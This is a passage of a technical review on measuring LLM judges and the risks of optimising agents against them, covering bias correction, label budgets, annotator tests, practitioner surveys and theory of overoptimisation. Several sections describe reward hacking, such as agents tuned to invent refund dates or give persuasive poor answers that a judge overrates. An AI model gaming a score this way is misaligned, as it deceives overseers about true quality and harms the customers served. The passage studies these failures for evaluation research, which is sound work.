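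The two rates also don't depend on the share of traces that are good. If the agent improved until 95% of its traces were good and the judge kept the same error rates, agreement would rise to 92% while kappa fell to 0.40. A team that watched only kappa might conclude that its judge had got worse.

### Correcting the judged pass rate

The judge passes 75% of the traces and people pass 70%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct this kind of bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that the judge passes most of the good traces and some of the bad ones:

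judged rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the formula gives (0.750 − 0.333) / (0.929 − 0.333), or 70%. The team already knew this figure for the 200 labelled traces, but the formula becomes useful when the judge grades the next 10,000, which nobody will label.

With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true pass rate is below about 82% and too low for any agent above that. The denominator, 0.595, is how many points the raw score rises for each point of true improvement, so an agent that gets five points better appears to improve by only about three.

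The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the team estimated the error rates from a small sample. For the shop's judge, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 70% ± 8 points, even with 10,000 judged traces. Averaging the team's 200 human labels without the judge would give an interval of about ± 6 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They compared seven models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than the human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough, so whether a judge improves precision depends on the task as well as the judge.

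### Measuring again after optimisation

The correction works only while the judge's error rates stay the same, and an optimiser can change them without changing the judge. Suppose 15 of the shop's 60 bad traces contain an invented refund date and the other 45 have different faults. The judge accepts all 15 with an invented date and 5 of the others, so its false-positive rate is 20 / 60, or 33%. An optimiser then finds an instruction that makes the agent invent more dates. The new agent still fails 60 traces out of 200, but 33 of them now contain an invented date. The judge accepts those 33 and 3 of the other 27, so its false-positive rate rises to 36 / 60, or 60%.

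True quality is still 70%, but the judged pass rate is now 0.929 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 83%. The old correction gives (0.83 − 0.333) / 0.595, which is also about 83%. Although the agent has not improved, the raw score rises by 8 points and the corrected score by more than 13, so the old correction makes the error larger. With the new false-positive rate, the formula gives 70%, but the team can learn that rate only by having people label traces from the optimised agent.

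A judge's error rates can differ between two models even when neither has been optimised against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but in the judges' raw scores it was about 12 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with one shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared 22 points worse under one judge and 33 points worse under the other. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them.

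Fiedler did not test an agent before and after optimisation. But optimisation also changes the outputs that the judge scores, and it selects them for high scores, so there is more reason to expect trouble in that case.

He got better results with PPI++, a method that needs fresh labels for each model:

estimate = human pass rate on the fresh labels + λ × (judged rate on all traces − judged rate on the labelled traces)

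The estimate starts from the human pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust for chance in which traces people labelled. For instance, people might pass 72% of 200 fresh traces from the optimised agent. If the judge passes 85% of the same traces but 83% of all traces, the labelled ones were probably slightly easier than average. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 72 − 0.5 × 2, or 71%. The method chooses λ from the data, and λ gets closer to zero the less well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at 14 or 15 points.

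Explosion's *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy* describes a judge for summaries of clinical case reports whose scores correlated at 0.28 with human scores on 30 examples. With so few examples, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Explosion then optimised the summariser against this judge, and the average score on 100 held-out reports rose from 53.9 to 68.1. The same judge graded the result, without a human check, so the higher score may reflect better summaries, more of the faults that the judge overlooks, or both.

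Even an accurate measurement of a judge's agreement with people on fixed outputs does not fully predict how the judge will behave as a reward. Training against judges with similar agreement can produce very different policies (see the later section on RL experiments).

### How many labels a small gain requires

A few hundred labels are enough to catch a large change in the judge. In the example, people would find about 60 bad traces among 200 fresh ones. That gives the team roughly an 86% chance of detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 33% to 60%.

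Confirming that the agent has improved by a few points takes many more human labels. The table shows how many a team needs for each version of the agent if the old version's true pass rate is 70% and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level.

| True gain | People only | With the shop's judge | With a judge that is right on 95% of good and bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|
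| 3 points | 3,550 | 2,150 | 790 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 760 | 280 |
| 10 points | 290 | 180 | 70 |

The last two columns assume that the team uses PPI++ and that the judge also grades a very large number of unlabelled traces. If the team used the Rogan–Gladen correction instead, it would need about 1,900 labels per version to detect a five-point gain with the shop's judge, which is more than it would need without any judge.

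Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 points. The example is a special case, because the judge's pass rate equals its false-positive rate, which makes the corrected pass rate zero. For the six models they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

Teams need fewer human labels if they run both versions on the same requests. If the human verdict changes on 15% of requests, with 10% getting better and 5% getting worse, about 470 requests are enough to detect the five-point gain. People grade both versions' outputs for each request, so this takes 940 labels, compared with 2,500 for two separate samples.

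It also helps to have enough bad traces. As an agent improves, a random sample contains fewer of them, which makes the false-positive rate harder to estimate. For the shop's judge, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a recommended split of about 84 bad and 116 good traces out of 200, whereas a random sample contains 60 and 140. The team should not find the extra bad traces by labelling only those the judge rejected, because that would leave out the bad traces it wrongly accepted.

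### When a judge may replace a human rater

An agreement of 85% does not by itself tell a team whether the judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the judge with individual people. At least three raters label the same 50 to 100 items. With raters called Ana, Ben and Chloe, the test works as follows:

1. Set Ana's labels aside. For each trace, count how many of the other two agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana.
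2. Calculate how often the judge did at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both. The results might be 88% and 92%.
3. Subtract a margin from Ana's figure, because human labels cost more, and test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than what remains.
4. Repeat this for Ben and Chloe, with a statistical adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

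Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts. On 100 traces with the figures above, the judge could beat Ana if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker. A judge that passes the test is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

They tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results varied a good deal within a single dataset. For replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects. The models tended to fail on aspects that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

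The test requires the same people to label every item, which many companies cannot arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their method repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks whether the three now agree less. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

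Prompts written by GEPA did not help in these tests. The small open models given GEPA's prompts passed in 18.8% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the standard prompt. GEPA greatly improved Dropbox's judge, but that judge used a much larger model, and a judge with lower error may still fall short of a human rater.

Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one dataset, of labelled photographs, because it had correct answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for choosing a judge for a fixed set of items, but it doesn't cover a judge whose scores an optimiser is maximising.

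### Disagreement between raters as a ceiling

Disagreement between people limits a judge's measured agreement with them, and a simple model shows by how much. If every rater applies the same standard but makes a mistake on 11% of traces, independently of the others, two raters will agree 80% of the time. A flawless judge would agree with any one rater only 89% of the time, and with the majority of three raters about 97% of the time.

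Agreement of 85% is close to the maximum if the team has one label per trace, but leaves considerable room for improvement if it has the majority label from three raters. Rater mistakes also distort the error rates. If 70% of traces are good, a flawless judge would appear to have a false-positive rate of 22% when compared with a single rater, because the rater marked some good traces as failures.

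A second person's review is fairer if it includes some traces on which the judge and the first rater agreed, as well as those on which they differed. Reviewing the disagreements alone can raise the measured agreement but never lower it, because it misses cases where both were wrong.

People may not share a standard in matters of taste. Omar and colleagues measured human agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, but works for any number of raters. Alpha was below 0.2 for most of the datasets in which people chose the output they preferred, and typically between 0.2 and 0.6 for judgements of irony, safety, persuasiveness and morality. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass their test when alpha was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

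They also simulated raters who belonged to two groups with different standards. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed the test, but a judge that followed the smaller one rarely did when the larger group dominated. An optimiser makes this problem more serious. If 60% of the shop's raters like short replies and 40% like longer ones, a judge that follows the majority will always prefer the short reply, and the optimiser will make every reply short. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group when the judge is supposed to represent them all. A team could also leave reply length out of the score.

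### Criteria that change during grading

Raters can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they partly work out those criteria by grading.

One of the shop's raters might pass the first 50 replies that say "by tomorrow" because they sound helpful. After reading a trace in which a customer complains that a promised refund never came, she starts failing every reply with an unsupported date. Her later labels are better, but they contradict her earlier ones. A judge tuned on all of them would receive opposite verdicts on nearly identical replies, and its measured agreement with her labels would fall even if it applied the new rule perfectly.

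This is a good reason to let people read and comment on traces before they write the rubric, as Mabrouk suggests. Once the rubric seems stable, the team can freeze its wording before labelling the test set. It can mix in a few early traces, with their old labels hidden, to check whether the rater still gives the same verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the team has to revise the rubric and relabel the affected traces before it measures the judge.

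Drift can continue after the agent is in use. Optimised agents produce replies that nobody considered when writing the rubric, and some of these replies will meet every criterion but still seem wrong to an experienced reader. The team then has to add a criterion, and it can't use its old labels to check the judge on that criterion.

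## Surveys and interviews: why teams hesitate to optimise automatically

Most teams that run agents still improve them by hand. In the most detailed study of deployed agents, only 9% of survey respondents used a prompt optimiser. Teams may hesitate because they cannot automate improvement until they have a score they trust. The survey results partly support this explanation but also fit others, and none of the surveys asked teams directly why they avoid optimisers.

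### How teams with deployed agents work

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners online. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. The researchers came mostly from universities and IBM. One of them, Lakshya Agrawal, also led the work on GEPA, a prompt optimiser, so the low figure for optimisers does not come from a group hostile to them.

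Of the 53 respondents who described how they write an agent's standing instructions, 34% wrote them by hand and 45% drafted them by hand with help from a language model. Another 9% used an optimiser, but that is only about five people, so the true share among similar teams could be anywhere from 4% to 20%. Of the 20 teams interviewed, only one had explored automated prompt optimisation.

Training was also uncommon. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the provider supplied them. Five used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, three of them only for some clients. One team, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained with RL.

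Among 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's work and 52% used a judge. Every interviewed team with a judge also had human reviewers. The judge rated its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest, so they could still catch some of the judge's mistakes.

### Larger surveys from companies and communities

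The software companies Notion and Vercel conducted the newest large survey with the venture investor Amplify Partners from May 16 to June 15, 2026. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents its results on evaluation. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is also a survey by a software vendor, which sells tools for building and evaluating agents. DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering & LLMs* comes from an online community of data professionals.

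| | Pan and colleagues | Notion and Yaron | LangChain | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April–November 2025 | May–June 2026 | November–December 2025 | 2025–26 |
| Respondents | 86, plus 20 interviewed teams | About 1,050 | 1,340 | Not given |
| Use a prompt optimiser | 9% | – | – | – |
| Fine-tune models | 5 of 20 teams | 26% | 43% | 29% |
| Use RL | 1 of 20 teams | 22% | – | – |
| Review by people | 74% | 61% | 60% | 38% |
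| Use a judge | 52% | 41% | 53% | – |
| Have an offline test set | 5 of 20 teams | 27% | 52% | – |
| No evaluation, or no formal process | – | 11% | 30% | 31% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Pan and colleagues counted a test set only if it was a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs, while LangChain counted any offline evaluation on test sets. The 61% in Yaron's results includes "vibe checks", in which someone reads a few outputs and forms an impression.

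The 22% for RL is surprisingly high compared with one team in 20 in the other study. RL may have spread between the two studies, but respondents in 2026 could also tick "reinforcement learning" without saying what they had trained or where the reward came from. Nearly half of all respondents that year had no fine-tuning pipeline. Amplify Partners put fine-tuning at 41% in the 2025 edition of the survey, and wording may also explain part of the apparent fall since then.

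The 2026 survey does not show how many teams use prompt optimisers. Its published figure of 80% for "prompting" could include both hand-written and optimised prompts. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) interprets the answers to mean that most respondents still just update their prompts.

The venture investor Tunguz (2025) surveyed 375 technical builders and reports that 88% used "automated methods for improving context". This appears to contradict the low figure for optimisers, but context can mean anything the model receives, including retrieved documents, and the chart's title lists "manual" among the methods. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how many teams let a program rewrite their prompts.

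### What a team cannot do without a trusted score

A team without a trusted score has trouble telling an improvement from luck. Suppose it tests prompts on 50 requests and its current prompt has a true pass rate of 70%. If it tries three new prompts that are equally good, the best of them will typically score about 75% by chance. If an optimiser tries 20 such prompts, the best will typically score just over 80%, assuming the prompts' chance errors are independent. An automatic search therefore needs a more precise score than an engineer comparing a few edits does.

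Rare failures are even harder to notice. If a new prompt mishandles one request in 200, a random test of 200 requests has a 37% chance of containing no such failure. This matters most for long prompts. Pan and colleagues found that 12% of prompts exceeded 10,000 tokens, often because teams had added safeguards and exceptions over time. If the test set contains no request that needs one of those exceptions, an optimiser could delete it without lowering the score.

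Galarza (2026), in *I cut a production prompt by 28%*, describes trading a little quality for a shorter prompt. He let a program revise the prompt over 65 rounds and says that quality fell by less than two points. He thinks this would have been unsafe without his evaluations. But a drop that small is hard to confirm, so even a team with evaluations can't always be sure how much quality it has lost.

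A team may also have to defend a prompt that none of its members wrote. According to *PrefPO* (2026), some earlier optimisers found odd phrases that raised scores but were hard for people to develop further. The paper proposes grading optimisers on how easy their prompts are to maintain. Without good test results, an engineer would struggle to justify keeping a strange instruction to a colleague who questioned it.

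This explanation predates today's optimisers. In 2024, the software developer Simon Willison mocked an article that told teams to "just" develop a scoring metric and let the model optimise itself. He called finding such a metric one of the hardest problems in generative AI.

### Evidence for and against the measurement explanation

Many teams struggle to measure how well their agents perform. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied, 15 had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Two of the teams needed months to collect and label test data. Errors by an agent that handled insurance approvals became apparent only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In DataTalks.Club's survey, evaluation and reliability was the most common challenge, named by 79% of respondents.

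*The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* (Wells, 2026) reports a survey of more than 500 practitioners in which 67% of teams used judges and 93% reported major reliability problems with them. Wells works in marketing at Galileo, which sells evaluation software, so the company benefits from a high figure. Even so, the most common complaint was inconsistent scores, which would mislead an optimiser.

A test can also give consistent results that don't predict how an agent will perform in real use. 8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype* (2026), a consultancy's notes from a LangChain conference, describes how Lyft tested an agent on simulated riders, then saw it perform poorly after launch. The simulated riders were patient and gave detailed answers, while real ones were impatient and replied in a word or two. An optimiser using that test would have tuned the agent to the simulated riders'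 behaviour.

Other results suggest that the lack of a benchmark is not the only reason teams hesitate. Five of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' study had built benchmarks, but only one of the 20 had explored prompt optimisation, so at least four teams had a benchmark and had not tried an optimiser. They may have distrusted their benchmarks.

Coding agents are another comparison, because compilers and test suites can check much of their work automatically. Pan and colleagues name two interviewed teams with this advantage. One had fine-tuned a model, as the measurement explanation would predict. But that team also had a large volume of work and spare company hardware, so cost could explain its choice equally well.

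### Cost, closed models and upgrades

Survey results differ on how much cost matters. In 2026, 40% of Notion's respondents said that cost regularly limited how ambitiously they used AI, and another 36% said it sometimes did. Six months earlier, LangChain found that respondents mentioned cost less often than in previous years. These answers concern AI spending in general, so they do not show whether a team rejected an optimiser because of its price.

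Costs also differ greatly between methods. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said that fine-tuning and RL took substantial effort to set up, which could easily deter a small team. A prompt search is much cheaper, and Mabrouk spent only two or three hundred dollars on model calls. Human labels are often the larger expense, but a team that can't afford them also can't measure its judge, so the cost and measurement explanations for its hesitation are the same.

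Lack of access to weights limits training, and 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models. But prompt optimisers work on closed models too, so lack of access cannot explain why so few teams used them.

Frequent model changes are a more general obstacle. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that a new model version could force them to repeat expensive training. It could also break prompts and tests built around an old model, and one team kept older models running for this reason. In the 2025 edition of Amplify's survey, more than half of respondents changed models at least monthly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on usage records from customers of its monitoring software, shows companies using more providers. Over a year, the shares of companies using Google's and Anthropic's models rose by 20 and 23 percentage points.

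For prompts, though, frequent changes are also a reason to automate. A team with a reliable score can rerun the optimiser after each change instead of repeating its manual work. Dropbox, for example, turned to an optimiser partly because adapting prompts by hand was slow.

### Review, control and prompts that work well enough

Some companies need approval from lawyers or compliance staff before they change an agent. 8th Light describes how this used to work at Chime, an American financial technology company. The legal team explained the rules at the start of a project and approved or blocked the product at the end, and a block sent the engineers back to the start of the development cycle. An optimiser that produced a new prompt every day would have been of little use under that process. Chime's compliance staff now help write the evaluations, and engineers learn of problems within hours.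 Review duties may therefore hold back optimisation mainly where reviewers have no test they accept.

When 29 respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, while only 17% chose compliance and user trust and 3% chose governance. The ranking covers agent development as a whole, so compliance could still be a reason that banks or hospitals avoid optimisers.

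Interviewees said they chose their prompting methods to keep control. They preferred methods they could understand and that let them make changes quickly. Pan and colleagues add, as speculation, that optimisers might create extra engineering work.

The 45% who draft prompts with a language model's help show that many teams are willing to use machine-written text. The model suggests new wording and a person decides whether to keep it, while GEPA automates both steps. People's reluctance to automate the decision fits a lack of trust in the score better than a dislike of machine-written prompts, though they may also keep making it themselves because it takes little time.

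Teams may also find editing prompts by hand good enough. Just over half of the prompts in Pan and colleagues' survey were under 500 tokens, short enough for one person to read and revise in a few minutes. Two interviewed teams said existing models met their needs without further training. In a 2026 interview with LinearB, Bryan Bischof, head of AI at the investment firm Theory Ventures, called prompt optimisation mostly a dead end.

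Teams are not generally satisfied with how well their agents work. In LangChain's survey, about a third of respondents named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production, and only 4% of Notion's respondents said their AI tools and infrastructure worked well. If teams still find hand-editing good enough, it is probably because they expect an optimiser to do little better, or believe that missing data and poor tools cause most of their failures.

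### Limits of the surveys

The people who answered were not a random sample. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey at AI events and on social media. People who attend such events are probably more likely than most engineers to have heard of prompt optimisers, so 9% could be too high for the whole industry. About 68% of Yaron's respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 100 people, where compliance reviews may be rarer than in a bank.

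The figure may also be out of date. Pan and colleagues opened their survey on July 28, 2025, days after Agrawal and colleagues published GEPA, and closed it three months later. Many respondents would have had little chance to try GEPA. The 2026 surveys do not count optimisers separately, so they do not show whether use has grown.

The reasons people give for not using an optimiser may also differ from their actual reasons. An engineer who has never tried an optimiser can truthfully say that she values control, and one whose team never built a test set may find it easier to blame frequent model upgrades. In DataTalks.Club's survey, 41% named a lack of skills or experience as a challenge, which suggests that some teams have never considered optimisers.

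None of these surveys reports how optimiser use differs between teams with and without a measured judge. Even that simple comparison would help, though it would not show whether having the judge led teams to use an optimiser or whether more skilled teams tend to have both. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of a group of teams a measured judge for their own agent, then counting how many in each half start to optimise automatically.

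## Theory: what maximising an imperfect score can do

Every judge makes mistakes, but many of them do no harm when its scores are used for optimisation. A mistake does harm only if it ranks a bad output above a good one and the optimiser can get the agent to produce the bad output. A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether its mistakes meet either condition.

### The gap between judged and true quality

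Wahi defines three quantities for a policy π, which can come from a new prompt, new weights or a rule for choosing between answers:

J(π) = average of R(x, y)

Ĵ(π) = average of R̂(x, y)

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

Here x is a request, y is an output from π, R is the output's true quality and R̂ is the judge's score. J is the expected true quality, Ĵ is the expected value of the judge's score and g is the proxy gap. Overoptimisation occurs at any step where Ĵ rises and J falls.

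A gap between judged and correct scores does not by itself mean that optimising the judged score will do harm. If a judge adds 0.1 to the correct score of every reply, g is 0.1 for every policy. The prompt with the higher judged score is still the better one, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so the extra 0.1 has no effect on training. The error matters only if the team reports the absolute score or compares it with a fixed pass mark. Conversely, optimising against a judge can ruin an agent even when the gap on the current agent is almost zero.

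### Picking the judge's favourite answer

Suppose an agent gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Share | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Poor | 38% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Poor but persuasive | 2% | 0 | 1.0 |

Most teams would be very happy with this judge. With a pass mark of 0.5, it agrees with people on 98% of answers. Its scores correlate with true quality at 0.93, and they average 0.58, close to the true average of 0.60.

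The simplest way to optimise against it is best-of-n: the agent answers n times and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A persuasive answer wins if at least one appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. An ordinary poor answer wins only if all n are ordinary poor ones, which has probability 0.38^n. That leaves:

P(good) = 0.98^n − 0.38^n

| n | True quality | Mean judge score | Bad answers the judge accepts | KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n |
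|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.58 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.80 | 79% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 72% | 0.86 | 100% | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.95 | 100% | 2.39 | 3.17 |

Four samples are enough to remove most ordinary poor answers. Beyond that, more samples mainly make persuasive poor answers more likely to appear. From n = 26, the agent performs worse than it did without selection, even though the mean judge score has kept rising.

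Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They call the best setting, here n = 4, the hacking threshold. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) plots the same rise and fall on school mathematics problems for several real reward models, which are networks trained to score outputs.

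True quality can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover, according to Khalaf and colleagues. Their theorem allows at most one turning point, but that limit appears too strict. If one answer in 10,000 were excellent and scored above the persuasive ones, true quality would rise, fall to about 3% and then recover at very large n.

The problem disappears if the judge in the example gives persuasive answers 0.7 instead of 1.0. It still wrongly passes them, so its agreement and false-positive rate stay the same. But good answers now score highest, and true quality becomes 1 − 0.4^n, which is 97% at n = 4 and keeps rising. The example shows that a score can leave out a good deal of the goal and still rank the best answers first. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that optimising an incomplete score inevitably leads to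 reward hacking.

Using only the pass/fail verdict would also help here. If the system picks at random among the answers that pass, true quality levels off at about 97%, because good answers outnumber persuasive ones by 30 to 1. Using only the verdict fails on requests the agent cannot answer well. If 5% of its answers to such a request are persuasive and the rest are plainly poor, best-of-64 returns a persuasive one 96% of the time.

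### How far optimisation moves the agent

The last two columns of the table show how far best-of-n moves the agent's answers from where they started. Many papers gave the KL divergence of best-of-n as exactly log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every possible answer is improbable, but loose when the top-scoring answer is common. In the example, persuasive answers start at one in 50, so the KL divergence cannot exceed log 50, or about 3.9, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases.

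The bound grows slowly, reaching only 5.9 at n = 1,000, but a small KL divergence does not make best-of-n safe. Taking the best of 64 samples was enough to ruin the example agent, at a KL divergence of only 2.39.

RL with a KL penalty produces the same rise and fall in true quality. The policy that best balances score against penalty weights each answer by e^(score/β). For the example agent, this gives a true quality of 89% at β = 0.2, 80% at β = 0.1 and 35% at β = 0.05. A suitable β therefore exists, but the judge's scores can't be used to find it, because they keep rising as β falls.

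Wahi gives a guarantee that holds for any method. If M is the range of the judge's errors, from its worst underrating to its worst overrating, the proxy gap can change by at most:

M × √(KL / 2)

In the example, M is 1.2. To guarantee that the gap grows by no more than 0.1, the team would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.014, about a tenth of the divergence that results from choosing the better of two answers. The guarantee is correct, but staying within that limit would rule out almost any useful optimisation of this agent.

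*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for a different penalty, the χ² divergence. Because it depends on the ratio of new to old probabilities rather than the logarithm of that ratio, it rises much more when a rare output becomes common. Between n = 4 and n = 64, the example's KL divergence grows about sixfold and its χ² divergence about 39-fold. The paper also applies the penalty to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes, since one unusual action early in a run can lead to entirely new situations. This gave better results on the true objective than penalising actions alone in all the paper's test environments, which included traffic control and language-model training.

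A KL penalty can fail completely if scores have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when huge errors are common enough, a policy can reach any average score by very rarely producing a vastly overrated output, while its KL divergence stays close to zero and its true quality doesn't improve. A judge with a fixed scale cannot give such scores. The paper also proves a reassuring result for milder errors, but it requires the errors to be independent of true quality. Persuasive answers violate this condition, because the judge's largest errors all fall on poor answers.

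### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two available policies, π and π′, in the wrong order:

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

Almost every proxy is provably hackable if policies can mix behaviours in any proportion. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as true quality does and proxies that score all policies equally, which are useless. The result still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the highest proxy score.

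A judge can be hackable even if it ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose excellent, mediocre and bad answers have true qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. An agent that always gives mediocre answers averages 0.8 with the judge but only 0.5 in true quality. An agent that gives excellent answers 60% of the time and bad ones otherwise averages 0.6 on both. A prompt optimiser that compares average scores would keep the first agent, although the second is better. Best-of-n would not make this mistake, because it compares individual answers.

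For a finite set of policies, however, such as a fixed list of prompts, Skalse and colleagues prove that some proxies are unhackable even though they differ from true quality. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the rooms that count. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Likewise, a rubric may be safe if it omits one minor criterion, but may not be if it omits several.

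Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A hackable proxy misranks at least one pair of policies, but the difference may be tiny and the optimiser may never find either policy. A judge also counts as hackable if it underrates excellent behaviour. An optimiser is unlikely to find such behaviour, which does no harm if it stays undiscovered.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition too strict. They start from a proxy that correlates with true quality on the original policy's behaviour, and count it as hacked only if optimisation leaves true quality below its starting level. In the best-of-n example, true quality begins to fall at n = 5, but hacking in their sense starts only at n = 26. Their definition marks where optimisation has done net harm, but a team that relied on it to detect problems would get no warning while quality fell from 90% to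 60%.

### Why an accurate judge can teach slowly

RL learns from differences between the scores of outputs that the agent actually produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between an output's score and the mean score for that request. They prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount is at least proportional to:

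(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer, however accurate the scores are.

For instance, a judge might give gibberish 0, the agent's poor answers 0.80 and its good answers 0.82. This ranking is correct, but the agent never writes gibberish, so the scores it receives differ by at most 0.02. If 60% of the agent's answers are good at the start and β is 0.1, the best trade-off between score and KL penalty raises true quality to only 65% with this judge, compared with 80% with the flawed judge from the best-of-n example. With β at 0.01, the accurate judge raises it to 92%, while the flawed one leads the agent to give almost only persuasive answers.

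Razin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and measured true quality with a separate reward model. One of their rewards ranked all outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. It improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards, one of which had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of pairs of the model's own outputs correctly. Across seven rewards, a small sample, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. The advantage of the less accurate rewards was temporary. With longer training, the true quality they produced levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

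GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which partly offsets this effect, so learning from a judge with compressed but noise-free scores is not necessarily slow. Learning would still be slow with a judge that often gives tied scores, as Landesberg's did.

The best judge also depends on the agent. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward can separate one model's outputs well but barely separate another's, and in their experiments different models learned best from different rewards. Best-of-n, however, uses only the ranking, so a judge that ranks perfectly is always the best choice.

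### Weights, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways a judge's error can spread through an agent's work. Selection can return only answers the agent already writes, so it usually takes hundreds of samples to find one that occurs once in 1,000. Training the weights can make that rare answer the normal one. A prompt can include an instruction to give that answer, and the instruction then applies to every request.

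Wahi shows that the relative safety of selection, prompt editing and training depends on where the judge's errors are. He modelled an invented system with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31. When the judge overrated rare outputs, a method that could adjust all the probabilities freely, standing in for training, raised true quality to 0.67 before lowering it to 0.40. Best-of-n selection reached 0.68 and then fell towards 0.10. A more restricted method, standing in for prompt edits, ended at 0.60. When the judge instead overrated a common output, the restricted method lowered true quality to 0.04, because its limits only kept it away from errors on rare outputs. Real prompts may behave quite differently from this stand-in.

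KL divergence has the same weakness as a measure of risk. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 has a proxy gap of 0.15, while a second policy with a divergence of 0.013 has a gap of 0.40, because the second policy moves towards the output that the judge overrates.

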